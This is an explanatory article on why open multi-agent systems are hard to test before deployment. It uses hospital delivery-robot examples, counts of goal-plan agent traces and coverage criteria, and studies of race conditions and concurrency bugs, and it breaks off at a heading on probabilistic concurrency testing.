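# Open multi-agent systems: how they are engineered and why they are hard to test before deployment

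## What open multi-agent systems are and what testing them requires

In computer science, an agent is a program, machine or person that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another. The environment is everything the agents sense and act on, and parts of it change by themselves, as when prices move or batteries drain. A system is open if its participants may join or leave while it runs and may come from different owners. In an electronic marketplace, for example, a firm's purchasing program deals with sales programs that other firms wrote, some of which may have joined within the past hour. Engineers have argued for more than twenty years about how thoroughly anyone can test such a system before putting it to use.

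Open systems differ in what their agents are made of. A sociotechnical system combines software agents with people. *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, a report by De Vos, Fornara and colleagues on a 2025 seminar, mentions hospital record systems in which software controls access but staff can override it in an emergency. A cyber-physical system joins software to machinery, as in a power grid. *Introduction to the special issue on challenges in agent-oriented software engineering* (Weyns and Müller, 2015) gives the power grid as an example of loosely coupled subsystems, some of which "come and go at will". A pervasive system consists of many small connected devices spread through a place, such as temperature sensors in a building. A device may drop out because its battery is flat or its radio signal is blocked, so the membership changes without anyone deciding that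 it should. Many real systems combine these types.

### Why engineers began to design with agents

Around 2000, large programs were usually built from objects, which are bundles of data and procedures that do nothing until another part of the program calls them. Such a program has a single flow of control, which an engineer can follow from call to call. Some programs ran several processes at once, but their designers mostly synchronised the processes strictly to keep the behaviour predictable.

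Zambonelli and Parunak (2004), in *Towards a paradigm change in computer science and software engineering*, argued that a growing share of software no longer fitted this picture because control had become decentralised. A phone, a factory controller and a remote server each keep their own flow of control even when connected. In a very large system, it is also easier to give each part its own job than to coordinate everything from one place. Once independently designed programs interact in the same environment, it can be hard to say which system a given component belongs to. The conditions in which software ran also kept changing. A plant's control system, for example, may have to run indefinitely while its owners install new machines, with new software, around it.

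The agent suited these conditions because it has its own flow of control and its own environment to deal with. The environment is important for testing. Older practice tended to "wrap" the outside world, representing it as an ordinary component of the program. The world does not behave like one, so it made the program unpredictable too. Zambonelli and Parunak pointed out that if engineers model the environment separately, they can confine the unpredictability to that model and treat their own components as deterministic. Scale also matters, since a method that works for a handful of agents may not work for a population. *Challenges and Research Directions in Agent-Oriented Software Engineering* (Zambonelli and Omicini, 2004) proposed studying these systems at micro, macro and intermediate "meso" scales, as physicists do with matter.

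Traditional testing compares the states a program passes through with the states its designers intended. Zambonelli and Parunak argued that autonomous agents in a changing environment can produce a practically uncountable number of states, so testers should stop looking for individual errors and check whether the system as a whole behaves as needed. Testers should also measure how it affects other systems, since these are already running in the same environment and nobody can stop them for a test. They concluded that the only way to understand a large open system is to run it and observe it.

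That last step goes too far. Zambonelli and Parunak supported it mostly with analogies to thermodynamics and complex systems, along with some observations of the web and file-sharing networks. A system can be unpredictable in its details and still obey a simple rule. Nobody can forecast where each car in a city will be at noon, yet an engineer can design a signal controller that never shows green to two crossing streams. Zambonelli and Parunak anticipated the objection that safety-critical software must be fully controllable. They replied that making a highly interactive system controllable may take more work than letting a reliable overall behaviour emerge. That may be true, but they gave no figures for the work involved, and the reply is least persuasive where one bad run can injure someone.

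### What the field counts as unsolved

In 2018, participants at the International Workshop on Engineering Multi-Agent Systems (EMAS), the specialists' main meeting, reviewed the state of the field. *Engineering Multi-Agent Systems* (Mascardi, Weyns and colleagues, 2019) lists thirteen open questions from the workshop. One was how to specify, design, verify, test and evolve these systems. Others were how to control the global behaviour of a decentralised system, how to cope with continuous change in the environment or in users' requirements, and how to scale up to real applications. A discussion group added the question of how to engineer interaction in open systems, and remarked that verification, data integrity, resource management and concurrency all become much harder once agents interact. Participants also acknowledged that programming languages made specially for agents had not caught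 on and that, among other weaknesses, these languages handled open systems poorly.

Seven years later the workshop repeated the exercise with sticky notes and votes, using a swarm of drones in a disaster as the shared example. *Engineering the Next Generation of Multi-Agent Systems* (Rodriguez, Bairy and colleagues, 2026) reports 8 votes for modelling the environment, 7 for explainability (making an agent's behaviour intelligible to people), 6 for communication and 5 for dynamic environments. Testing and verification received fewer votes.

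This does not show that testing had been solved, because the participants were a self-selected group and only a few votes separated the items. The group on environment modelling also raised testing, as validation: when it looked for solutions, 6 votes went to validating models as they evolve, through simulation, run-time monitoring and repeated experiments. Rodriguez and colleagues say that many of the core challenges of 2018 are still present, and that more capable agents do not remove them.

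The more capable agents they have in mind are language-model agents, whose decisions come from a large language model that can call tools. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts them with traditional agents, which operate on explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans. A tester can at least read a traditional agent's plans, but a language-model agent has no comparable list, because its behaviour comes from what the model absorbed in training, together with its prompt, memory and tools. By May 2026 researchers had begun to combine the two traditions. EMAS's *Programme* for that month lists 39 papers on established agents, generative agents and hybrids of the two, and a panel on what each community could learn from the other.

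### What a test consists of

The rest of this section uses the example of a hospital with three delivery robots, A, B and C, which share a corridor. A ten-metre stretch of the corridor is too narrow for two robots to pass each other. All three robots are programmed to check the narrow stretch with a sensor, enter if it is empty, and otherwise wait.

A test of this arrangement has four parts. The set-up fixes the starting conditions, with A at the west end, B at the east end, C on its charger and the corridor clear. The inputs are what the tester then sends to the system, such as a delivery order to A at the start and another to B five seconds later. The run is what happens next, and the trace is the sequence of steps the system takes during the run. The oracle is the means of deciding whether the observed behaviour is correct. Here it could be a rule that the test fails if two robots come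 within 30 centimetres of each other or if either delivery takes longer than two minutes.

Oracles are often the part of testing that takes the most effort. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) use the term "test oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input, and note that without an automated oracle a person has to make the judgement. Checking a distance of 30 centimetres is easy to automate, but it is harder to write down a test for whether a robot gave way to a patient on crutches soon enough.

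One test shows little, so testers build a suite of them and can use a coverage criterion to decide when the suite is large enough. The criterion states which parts or behaviours of a program the tests must exercise, for instance that every branch of every decision must execute at least once. Two tests meet that criterion for the corridor program, one in which the robot finds the stretch empty and enters, and one in which it finds the stretch occupied and waits. Neither test has two robots checking the stretch at the same moment, and the criterion doesn't require one that does, because that situation is not a branch in any robot's program.

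The three ways to gain confidence in a system are proof, testing and monitoring. A proof covers every behaviour that a mathematical model of the system allows. If the model assumes that the sensor always detects a robot in the narrow stretch, the proof holds only while that is true. Testing examines the real system, or a simulation of it, but only in the runs the tester chose. Monitoring examines the real system in use, so it detects a problem only after the problem has begun. Runtime verification is the strict form of monitoring, in which software checks the actual trace against a stated property while the system runs. De Vos and colleagues make a related distinction for systems that must follow policies. They use "verification" for checking whether the interactions as designed respect the policy, and "compliance" for checking whether the interactions that took place deviate from it. An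 open system can pass verification and still fail on compliance, because its designers did not write all of the participants.

### Four sources of unpredictability

Now suppose that A and B receive their orders in the same second. Each robot checks the stretch and then enters it, and these four steps can happen in six orders. In two of them, one robot completes both steps before the other starts, so the second robot finds the stretch occupied and waits. In the other four, both robots check before either enters, so both find the stretch empty, go in, and meet head-on.

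The set-up and inputs are identical in all six cases and only the order of events differs, so one passing run does not show that every run from the same start would pass. If only a tenth of a second passes between checking and entering, and the robots seldom reach the stretch together, a tester could repeat the test a hundred times without seeing the failure. The same problem can arise inside a single agent. Mascardi and colleagues report that, at the 2018 workshop, Fernández Díaz, Benac Earle and Fredlund examined Jason, a language for programming agents that pursue goals using stored plans, and described how an agent's simultaneous activities can interfere with one another and how events can arrive at unexpected times. Many of the remedies are optional settings of the language's implementation, so a reader who has only the source code may be unable to tell how the program will behave.

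Physical noise prevents testers from controlling a robot's inputs exactly. In an ordinary software test, the program receives the number the tester types. A robot's program receives data that also depends on wheel slip and sensor error. Suppose the program treats the stretch as occupied if the range sensor reports an obstacle closer than 10 metres, and the tester places a trolley at exactly 10 metres. With a sensor error of a few centimetres in either direction, the robot will enter in roughly half the runs and wait in the other half, even though the intended input was the same every time. The tester can repeat the test and report a pass rate, but then somebody has to decide what pass rate is good enough.

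Noise also contributes to the first problem. If a wheel slips for a tenth of a second, the robot arrives later, and that delay alone can change which robot checks first.

The corridor itself also changes. A fire door closes automatically at eight in the evening, a cleaner leaves the floor wet, and low sun blinds a sensor for twenty minutes on winter afternoons. The tester's description of the set-up may stop being true during the run, and almost certainly will in the months after deployment. Sensor error scatters around a value, and an engineer can measure that scatter in advance, but a closed fire door is a new situation that may not be on the tester's list. Building a mock corridor in a laboratory keeps the environment still and makes the results repeatable, but the results then describe the mock corridor rather than the real one.

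Then the hospital leases a floor-cleaning machine from another company. Its own robots follow a convention for disputes, that the robot with the earlier letter goes first. The cleaning machine has no letter. Robot B and the machine come face to face, and both stand there for two minutes. Which of them behaved incorrectly? The convention gives no answer, so an oracle based on it gives none either. An oracle that looks only at the delay can report a failure, though it cannot tell the hospital whose program to change. The unknown newcomer weakens the coverage criterion too, since nobody can count the untested branches of a program they are not allowed to read. And no set-up can include a machine that its manufacturer has not yet designed. (Formal models of openness commonly get round this by assuming that newcomers follow a known template.)

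Some of these four problems are easier to solve than others. A tester who controls the software that schedules the robots' steps can force all six orders in turn, and better sensors reduce noise. The changing environment and the newcomer are harder to deal with by technique alone, because the tester lacks information about the future. The hospital could still shrink the gap with a rule, such as admitting only machines that obey a published right-of-way convention. It would then have to test whether each new machine obeys the convention, which is a much smaller job than testing the machine against everything it might meet. The rule would also make the system somewhat less open.

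### Emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that comes from the interactions among its agents and isn't in any single agent's program. Suppose the engineers deal with head-on meetings in the corridor by adding a rule that a robot which meets another in the narrow stretch must back out, wait five seconds and try again. They test the rule on one robot with a dummy in its path, and it works. Then robots A and B meet. Both back out, wait five seconds, find the stretch empty and go in again. If their timing matches exactly, they will repeat this until a battery runs down, and no medicine will arrive even though the robots never collide and each follows its rule correctly.

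Programmers call this a livelock, and the well-known fix is to make each robot wait for a random time, so that one eventually gets through first. Physical noise may be enough to break the livelock, since two real robots rarely stay in step for long. The fault would then appear in a noise-free simulation but not in the building. Zambonelli and Parunak made the more general point that designers can treat the dynamics of the environment as a danger to defend against or as something to exploit.

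Information can produce emergent effects as readily as movement can. Suppose the hospital has a second corridor, and every robot uses a shared map of congestion to choose the emptier route. If all the robots read the map at the same moment, they all choose the same corridor, it fills up, and at the next update they all switch. Varga presented a study of a similar problem in city traffic at the 2018 workshop. According to Mascardi and colleagues' summary, what self-interested route planners expect about future traffic affects how well traffic flows as a whole, and those expectations depend on the information available to the planners. A designer may therefore improve traffic more by changing that information than by changing the planners.

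Emergent behaviour can be foreseeable, although people sometimes use "emergent" to mean "unforeseeable". Anyone who had traced two identical robots through the new rule on paper would have found the livelock. Tracing by hand stops working as agents and rules multiply, and Zambonelli and Parunak cite work on networks in which a slight change in who interacts with whom altered the behaviour of the whole. The disagreement about testing is over how much of this difficulty is a matter of principle and how much comes from lacking a better tool.

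Because of emergence, testing each robot separately cannot replace testing the group. The oracle has to measure a property of the whole group, such as deliveries per hour, and the group under test has to be the right size. Suppose a robot needs 20 seconds to cross the narrow stretch and only one may be in it at a time, which allows 180 crossings an hour. A robot that makes 20 deliveries an hour needs 40 crossings, out and back. Four robots need 160, which fits, although they will sometimes queue. Five would need 200. The fifth robot can therefore add at most 10 deliveries an hour, where its owner expected 20, and it makes the other four wait longer. A test with four robots could meet its delivery target without revealing this problem, and in an open system the tester does not know whether there will be four robots or five.

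## Counting the behaviours of a single agent program

The robots in the hospital corridor were hard to test because they affected one another. A single agent that recovers from setbacks can also be hard to test, because it has many ways of carrying out the same task. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, calculated how many ways there are for one widely used kind of agent. They left out parallel activity, whose effect on testing was already well understood, to measure what flexible behaviour adds by itself.

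### How a goal-plan agent runs

A goal-plan agent, also called a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, pursues goals by choosing among stored plans and trying another when one fails. Each plan specifies the event it responds to, usually the arrival of a new goal. The plan also has a context condition, which defines the situations in which the agent may use it, and a body, which is a sequence of steps. Each step is either an action or a sub-goal, and the agent has further plans for each sub-goal.

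Winikoff and Cranefield use the example of an agent that wants to get home and has three plans. It can take the train if it believes one is about to leave, cycle if it has a bicycle and the weather is dry, or take the bus in any circumstances. When it adopts the goal, the agent finds the plans that respond to it, keeps those whose conditions hold at that moment, picks one and carries out its steps in order. Suppose it picks the train, walks to the station and learns that the trains are delayed. That step fails, so the whole plan fails. The agent then checks the conditions again, leaving out the plan it has already tried. If it is raining, only the bus remains. If the bus plan then fails because the drivers are on strike, but the rain has stopped, the agent can still cycle. The goal fails only when no untried plan applies.

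The agent in the example has already walked to the station, so its next plan has to start from there, whereas a program that plans a route in advance can discard a bad route before anyone takes it. A failed attempt is therefore part of the agent's trace, and two runs that end with the same successful plan count as different behaviours if different failures came first.

### From six traces to six trillion

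An agent has one goal and two plans for achieving it, each consisting of a single action, *a* or *b*. It can start with either plan and try the other if the first fails. If it starts with *a*, then *a* may succeed, *a* may fail and *b* succeed, or both may fail. Starting with *b* gives three more possibilities, so there are six traces, four in which the agent achieves the goal and two in which it does not. If the agent did not try the other plan after a failure, there would be two successful traces and two failed ones.

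For larger programs, Winikoff and Cranefield assumed a regular tree of goals and plans with four parameters:

- *j* is the number of plans available for each goal.
- *k* is the number of sub-goals in each plan, except in the plans at the bottom of the tree, which have none.
- *d* is the depth, meaning the number of layers of goals.
- *ℓ* is the number of actions before, between and after the sub-goals of a plan. A plan at the bottom consists of *ℓ* actions.

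Write S for the number of successful traces and F for the number of failed ones. A bottom plan has depth 0, a goal at depth *d* has plans at depth *d*−1, and a plan at depth *d* has sub-goals at depth *d*. The counts then follow from the bottom upwards:

- S(plan, 0) = 1 and F(plan, 0) = ℓ, because all the actions must succeed for the plan to succeed, and any one of them can be the one that fails.
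- S(goal, d) = S(plan, d−1) × [j + j(j−1) F(plan, d−1) + … + j! F(plan, d−1)ʲ⁻¹]. The terms in the brackets cover the cases in which no plan, one plan, and so on up to *j*−1 plans fail before one succeeds.
- F(goal, d) = j! × F(plan, d−1)ʲ, because every plan must fail, and the agent may try them in any order.
- S(plan, d) = S(goal, d)ᵏ, because all *k* sub-goals must succeed.
- F(plan, d) = ℓ + [F(goal, d) + ℓ S(goal, d)] × [1 + S(goal, d) + … + S(goal, d)ᵏ⁻¹], which adds up the places where the plan can break off.

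The traces can be counted by hand for a program with two plans per goal, two sub-goals per plan and one action in each position. A goal at the bottom level has four successful traces and two failed ones, as in the case above. A plan one level up consists of an action, a sub-goal, an action, another sub-goal and a final action. It can succeed in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. It can fail in 31 ways: at the first action (1), at the first sub-goal (2), at the middle action after any success of the first sub-goal (4), at the second sub-goal (4 × 2 = 8) or at the last action (4 × 4 = 16).

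A goal with two such plans can succeed at the first attempt in 2 × 16 = 32 ways, or at the second attempt, after any of the 31 possible failures of the first plan, in 2 × 31 × 16 = 992 ways. The goal therefore has 1,024 successful traces and 2 × 31 × 31 = 1,922 failed ones. Adding one more layer produces a program with 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions, which has 6,332,669,231,104 successful traces and about 18 trillion failed ones. A tester who ran a thousand tests a second would need about 200 years to run every successful trace once. Without retrying, the same program has 128 successful traces.

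The growth comes from the 992. When the agent retries, each of the 31 ways of failing begins further traces instead of ending the attempt, and this multiplication repeats at every level. The order of the plans also contributes, because Winikoff and Cranefield let the agent try its plans in any order, since a plan that does not apply now may apply later. If the agent always tried them in one fixed order, the same counting method would give about 12.5 million successful traces instead of 6.33 trillion. A designer can therefore remove much of the growth by fixing the order, without giving up retrying, though 12.5 million is still far more than 128.

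Adding plans also makes more work for testers than for programmers. A programmer can write a new plan for a goal without changing the code that sets the goal, which is one attraction of this kind of agent. But the number of successful traces rises from 4 for a goal with two one-action plans to 15 with three and 64 with four.

### Comparison with ordinary programs

To see whether agent programs have unusually many paths, Winikoff and Cranefield compared them with ordinary programs built from single statements, sequences and two-way choices, with no loops. For each agent program, they calculated the largest number of paths possible in an ordinary program with as many statements as the agent had actions.

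| Plans per goal, sub-goals per plan, depth | Goals | Actions | Successful traces without retrying | Successful traces with retrying | Most paths in an ordinary program of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 21 | 62 | 128 | 6.33 × 10¹² | 6.97 × 10⁹ |
| 3, 3, 3 | 91 | 363 | 1,594,323 | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 5.39 × 10⁵⁷ |
| 2, 3, 4 | 259 | 776 | 1.10 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹²³ |
| 3, 4, 3 | 157 | 627 | 1.05 × 10¹⁰ | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 5.23 × 10⁹⁹ |

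The agent programs have more paths in every row, even though they are compared with the maximum for ordinary programs, which few ordinary programs come near. Of the 8,448 possible programs with seven statements, only 32 have the maximum of 12 paths, and the average is about 4.4. The agent programs have more paths only because they can retry. Without retrying, each has far fewer traces than the ordinary maximum.

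However, the comparison matches programs by size, not by what they do. An ordinary program that recovered from failures as flexibly as the agent would have at least as many paths and would probably be longer. The figures therefore reflect flexible recovery more than they reflect agent programming languages, which let a programmer express such recovery in very few lines.

### How far the model matches real agents

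The count depends on an abstract model, so Winikoff and Cranefield checked the model against JACK, a commercial platform for goal-plan agents. They programmed two small trees in JACK, with actions that failed on command, and a test program tried every combination of choices and failures. JACK produced exactly the traces the model predicted, 6 for the smaller tree and 162 for the larger. The check confirms that the model describes how JACK handles plans, and probably how closely related platforms do. Platforms that handle failure differently need their own analysis. In Jason, for example, a failed plan triggers a new event, and the programmer decides how the agent should respond.

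The regular shape of the trees is a bigger assumption, and Winikoff and Cranefield call it "clearly unrealistic". To see how much it mattered, they looked for a real application whose developers had published its structure. They found few candidates and chose a system at the carmaker Daimler in which agents ran business processes. Its published tree has 57 goals, and only the goals at the bottom have alternative plans.

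Without retrying, the Daimler tree has 294,912 successful traces. With retrying, the number depends on how many actions each bottom plan contains, which the published diagram does not show. One action per plan gives about 9.7 × 10¹¹ successful traces, two give 6.3 × 10¹⁵ and four give 3.0 × 10²⁰. Winikoff and Cranefield describe these numbers as somewhat smaller than those for the regular trees, but the difference is large. With one action per plan, the 57-goal Daimler tree has fewer traces than the regular tree with 21 goals. The number of goals is therefore a poor guide to the number of behaviours, and the largest figures in the table should not be taken as typical of working systems. Even so, no test suite could cover a trillion traces, and that is a low estimate because the real plans contained decisions of their own.

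Daimler's developers reported a more ordinary kind of trouble with testing. They used one process model to cover ten test scenarios, and found that testing took noticeably more effort as the model and the number of scenarios grew. One of their main difficulties was finding context conditions that gave the right result in all ten scenarios. They also wrote that variables shared among many conditions created dependencies, so one change could affect a large part of the process. A count of paths does not measure that problem because it leaves out the content of the conditions.

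### What retrying gains

Retrying multiplies the ways a run can fail but makes failure much less likely. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated the chance that the top-level goal fails in a program with three plans per goal and three sub-goals per plan.

| Chance that an action fails | Depth | Goal fails, without retrying | Goal fails, with retrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 30% | 0.64% |
| 5% | 3 | 72% | 0.81% |
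| 5% | 4 | 98% | 0.86% |
| 1% | 2 | 7% | 0.006% |
| 1% | 3 | 22% | 0.006% |
| 1% | 4 | 55% | 0.006% |

A bigger program contains more actions that can go wrong, and without retrying, a single failure makes the goal fail. With retrying, the goal fails only if all three plans fail. In the first row, each of the top goal's plans fails about 18.6% of the time, so all three fail about 0.64% of the time (0.186 × 0.186 × 0.186 ≈ 0.0064).

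That multiplication is valid only if the plans fail independently, as Winikoff and Cranefield assumed. A delivery robot with three routes to a ward gains nothing from the second and third if its motor has burnt out. An agent may also find that none of its remaining plans applies. When Winikoff and Cranefield added a 5% chance of this at each point of choice, the failure rate in the third row rose from 0.86% to 16.5%. Retrying still helps a great deal in that case, but how much depends on whether the other plans can work when the first has failed.

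A low failure rate also does not directly show whether the agent behaves correctly, because this analysis counts a run as successful if the agent achieves its goal. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic-control agent that successfully turns every light at a junction green, which is incorrect behaviour. An agent that fails because it cannot route cars across a bridge closed by an accident is behaving correctly. Testers look for incorrect behaviour, which could occur in any of the trillions of traces, whether or not the agent reaches its goal.

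Those traces are not equally likely, though. In the 62-action program, a run with no failures carries out 13 actions. If each action fails 1% of the time, about 88% of runs have no failures, and these follow only 128 different traces, all of which a tester could run. In the remaining 12%, the agent recovers from at least one failure. These runs are the problem for testing, because recovery is the reason for building the agent this way.

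Excluding traces with many failures reduces the number but still leaves too many to test. When Winikoff and Cranefield counted only the traces of the 91-goal program in which at most a tenth of the actions fail, about 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ successful traces remained.

They add that failed runs are particularly hard to test because many are possible but they seldom happen. This is true for a tester who waits for failures to occur, but one who can simulate an agent's actions can make those actions fail on command, as their own experiment with JACK did. Such a tester can produce any particular trace, though not all of them.

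### Is covering every path the right standard?

Winikoff and Cranefield measured how hard an agent program is to test by counting the tests needed to exercise every path through it, a coverage criterion called "all paths". They concluded that testing a whole goal-plan system is not feasible. The main objection is that the criterion is too strict. An ordinary program of 62 statements can have nearly seven billion paths, yet programs of that size are not considered untestable.

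They anticipated the objection and gave two replies. The first is that engineers reject the criterion mainly because loops create infinitely many paths, and the trees in their analysis have no loops. This does not help much, since 6 trillion tests are as impractical as infinitely many. The second, better reply is that an agent's history matters. A plan that works as the agent's first attempt may not work after another plan has failed halfway and changed the situation, so tests need to cover combinations of events as well as single events.

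Winikoff (2016), in *How Testable are BDI Agents*, addressed the objection by repeating the analysis with a weaker criterion, branch coverage. This is the every-branch rule from the corridor example, which lets tests take the branches in any combination and which software engineers generally regard as the minimum. In the full workshop paper, Winikoff presents all paths as the upper bound and branch coverage as the lower.

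For the goal with two one-action plans, all-paths coverage and branch coverage both require six tests, because each of the six traces ends in a branch that no other trace takes. The criteria differ when one sub-goal follows another. If each of two successive sub-goals can succeed in four ways, there are 16 combinations, and all-paths coverage requires a test of each. Four tests can cover every successful branch, because each test can take one branch in the first sub-goal and another in the second. Each further sub-goal multiplies the number of paths but only adds to the number of branches.

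The results were therefore much lower. The program with 6.33 trillion successful traces needs 78 tests for branch coverage. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) extended the analysis and reported higher figures, such as 141 for the same program when every choice has an added branch for the case where no plan applies. It also allowed the ordinary programs to have exception handlers, pieces of code that run only when something goes wrong. This makes the comparison fairer, since an agent program's retrying is also a way of dealing with errors. Field studies of real software had found that up to about 1% of statements are handlers, and Winikoff used that proportion.

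| Actions or statements | Agent program, 2016 analysis | Agent program, 2017 analysis | Ordinary program without handlers, at most | Ordinary program with 1% handlers, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 78 | 141 | 62 | 122 |
| 363 | 2,961 | 6,391 | 363 | 1,801 |
| 776 | 808 | 1,585 | 776 | 6,940 |
| 627 | 4,767 | 10,777 | 627 | 4,362 |

An automated test suite could run the number of tests needed for any of the agent programs. In most cases agent programs still need more tests than ordinary ones, but only a few times as many, and in the third row the ordinary program with handlers may need more. The number of plans per goal matters most. The two programs with three plans per goal need thousands of tests, while the largest program, which has two, needs far fewer. Winikoff also found that switching off retrying hardly reduces the number of tests needed for branch coverage, although it reduces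 the number of paths enormously. The 2014 finding about retrying therefore concerns combinations of events, and it matters to a tester only to the extent that those combinations matter.

The combination of branches a program takes sometimes matters a great deal. Suppose a hospital robot collects medicine by a short or a long route, then reaches the ward by a lift or a ramp. The long route uses much of the battery, and the ramp needs a lot of power. The robot passes two tests, one with the long route and the lift, and another with the short route and the ramp. Together these tests cover every branch, but neither tries the long route followed by the ramp, which is the only combination that makes the robot stall.

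This example supports Winikoff and Cranefield's point about history but also shows the limit of their argument. The tester needed one more combination, chosen because the battery links the two decisions, rather than every combination in the program. The number of tests an agent requires depends on how many of its decisions are linked in this way, which neither analysis measures. For the smallest program in the tables, the number is between 141 and several trillion, too wide a range to settle whether such agents are testable in practice.

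Testers can instead derive tests from what the system is supposed to do, without counting paths and branches. Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems*, applied this method to a simulation in practical use that models how civilians behave in a bushfire, and found requirements that it did not meet. Such tests can find real faults in an agent program even though they leave many of its paths untested.

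### What the count leaves out

Both criteria consider only the path through a program, not the data. Winikoff and Cranefield mention a program whose only statement squares a number. It has one path, so a single test covers it completely, yet its behaviour varies with the number it receives. Likewise, a robot's plan for crossing a corridor may work at one speed and fail at another, even when the robot follows the same steps in the same order.

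The environment appears in the count only as a reason for actions to fail. A failure caused by a locked door and one caused by an empty battery count as the same event, although the agent's next plan may cope with the door and not with the battery, so in this respect the count is too low. It may also be too high, because some of the traces it separates could be equivalent for a tester. If an agent tries two doors, finds both locked and then takes the stairs, the order in which it tried the doors may not matter. Winikoff and Cranefield thought that such patterns might make agents easier to test, but they had not established that the patterns exist.

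They also assumed that an agent pursues one goal at a time and finishes each sub-goal before starting the next. If it works on two at once, their steps can interleave, and the number of traces rises again.

Finally, the count covers only one agent. Winikoff and Cranefield suggest that a group working towards a common goal could be treated as sharing one large tree, with different agents responsible for different parts. An engineer could draw such a tree for three robots from the same manufacturer, but once the leased cleaning machine joins them, nobody has the whole tree to count.

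## How the order of events multiplies the behaviours to test

Winikoff and Cranefield counted the behaviours of one agent that does one thing at a time. When several agents run at once, their steps can also happen in different orders, called interleavings, and even a small system has a huge number of them. Testing takes less work than trying every order, though, because many orders have the same effect and most known ordering faults depend on only a few events. Tools that use these facts work well, provided the tester controls when each participant acts.

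### Counting the orders

Suppose that three agents carry out five steps each, and that each agent always takes its own steps in the same order. A run then has 15 positions to fill. There are 3,003 ways to choose five of them for the first agent and 252 ways to choose five of the remaining ten for the second, and the third agent takes what is left. That makes 3,003 × 252 = 756,756 orders. For *n* agents with *m* steps each, the number is

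(nm)! / (m!)ⁿ

The numerator counts every arrangement of all the steps. Dividing by m! once for each agent removes the arrangements that put that agent's steps out of order. For the two robots in the hospital corridor, with two steps each, the formula gives 4!/(2!)² = 6, as before.

At a thousand tests a second, a tester could run all 756,756 orders in 13 minutes. A fourth agent raises the number to 11.7 billion, which would take 136 days. Three agents with ten steps each have 5.6 trillion possible orders, which would take 176 years. The number of agents and steps can vary in an open system, so any of these totals could apply.

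### A race condition

A race condition is a fault that appears or not depending on which of several events happens first. Suppose that a ward has 10 doses of a drug, that robots A and B each collect one, and that each robot then updates a shared stock record:

1. A reads the record and finds 10.
2. B reads the record and finds 10.
3. A subtracts one and writes 9.
4. B subtracts one and writes 9.

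The record now shows 9 doses, but the ward has 8. Both robots followed their programs and neither reported an error, so the mistake may surface only when a nurse reaches for a dose that isn't there. If A had written before B read, the record would be right. As in the corridor, four of the six orders go wrong. (A race between Amazon's own automated programs set off the company's large outage of October 2025.)

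Repeating the test may not reproduce the failure, because the order of events depends on network delays and on what else the computers are doing. Even a line of code added to log each step can delay one robot enough to hide the fault.

In *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010) measured how rare such failures can be. They ran six programs with known ordering bugs a million times each under heavy load. One program failed in 0.74% of its runs. At that rate, a tester who repeated the test a hundred times would see no failure about 48% of the time. Three of the programs never failed in a million runs.

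### Orders that make no difference

Most of the 756,756 orders are duplicates for a tester. Suppose that only two of each agent's five steps touch the shared record, one to read it and one to write it, and the other three are private calculations. Moving a private step of A before or after a step of B changes nothing. Only the order of the six shared steps matters, and the formula gives 6!/(2!)³ = 90 such orders. Swapping two consecutive reads also has no effect, which leaves 36 distinct orders. In six of these, each agent reads and writes the record before the next one reads it, so the record ends up correct.

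This saving is called partial-order reduction. The tester, or more often a tool, runs only one order from each group of equivalent orders. Burckhardt and colleagues relied on the same equivalence in their tool, which allowed switches between threads (separate flows of control within a program) only at operations through which threads can affect one another. This cut the number of steps to consider by several orders of magnitude.

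The saving depends on knowing which steps are private. Inside a computer, a tool can check which parts of memory each step uses. With robots, private steps are harder to identify. Two robots driving along separate corridors may still share a radio channel or be heading for the same lift. If the tester wrongly treats such steps as private, the reduction will skip orders that could change the outcome.

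### How many events a real bug needs

The number of distinct orders still grows quickly as agents share more steps, but testers could concentrate on small groups of steps if most bugs depended on the order of only a few events. *Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) examined 105 concurrency bugs from MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice and found this pattern in most of them. About 92% were certain to appear once a particular order held among at most four operations, such as reading a variable or acquiring a lock. Of the 105 bugs, 101 involved no more than two threads, even though the servers among these programs could run hundreds or thousands.

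For the three agents above, there are 1,365 ways to pick four of the 15 steps and at most 24 orders for each group of four, which gives at most 32,760 cases. Each run covers one order for all 1,365 groups. Testing small groups instead of complete orders reduces the number of cases even more for longer programs, because the number of small groups grows far more slowly than the number of complete orders.

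*A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in the core of an operating system. Of 200 bugs, 98.5% needed only one or two threads. But 27.5% appeared only if a specific interrupt (a signal from a device that makes the processor break off its current work) occurred. And 45% could not appear in the virtual machines used by the leading automated testing service for Linux, because those machines lack the hardware the bugs depended on. A bug can therefore involve very few participants and still be missed because the test lacks one of them.

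Programs on different machines affect one another through messages rather than shared memory. The TaxDC study examined 104 ordering bugs in four distributed systems: Cassandra, HBase, Hadoop MapReduce and ZooKeeper. It traced most of them to messages that arrived at a bad moment, according to *[Paper review] TaxDC* (2016), a researcher's commentary on the study.

These samples probably make bugs look simpler than they are. Lu and colleagues and Gong and colleagues both studied bugs that developers had already understood and fixed, and a bug that needs ten events in a rare order is less likely to be understood and fixed. Lu and colleagues accept that unreported bugs may differ from the ones they studied, but consider them less important. That judgement is reasonable for an office program that crashes once a year, but less so for a machine that could injure someone.

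One of the MySQL bugs did not come from any small group of events. A monitoring thread restarted the server whenever another thread had waited too long for a lock. With 2,048 worker threads, long waits were normal, so the server kept crashing. The fifth robot in the corridor similarly caused trouble through crowding, and testing every pair of robots would not have found the problem.

### Probabilistic concurrency testing

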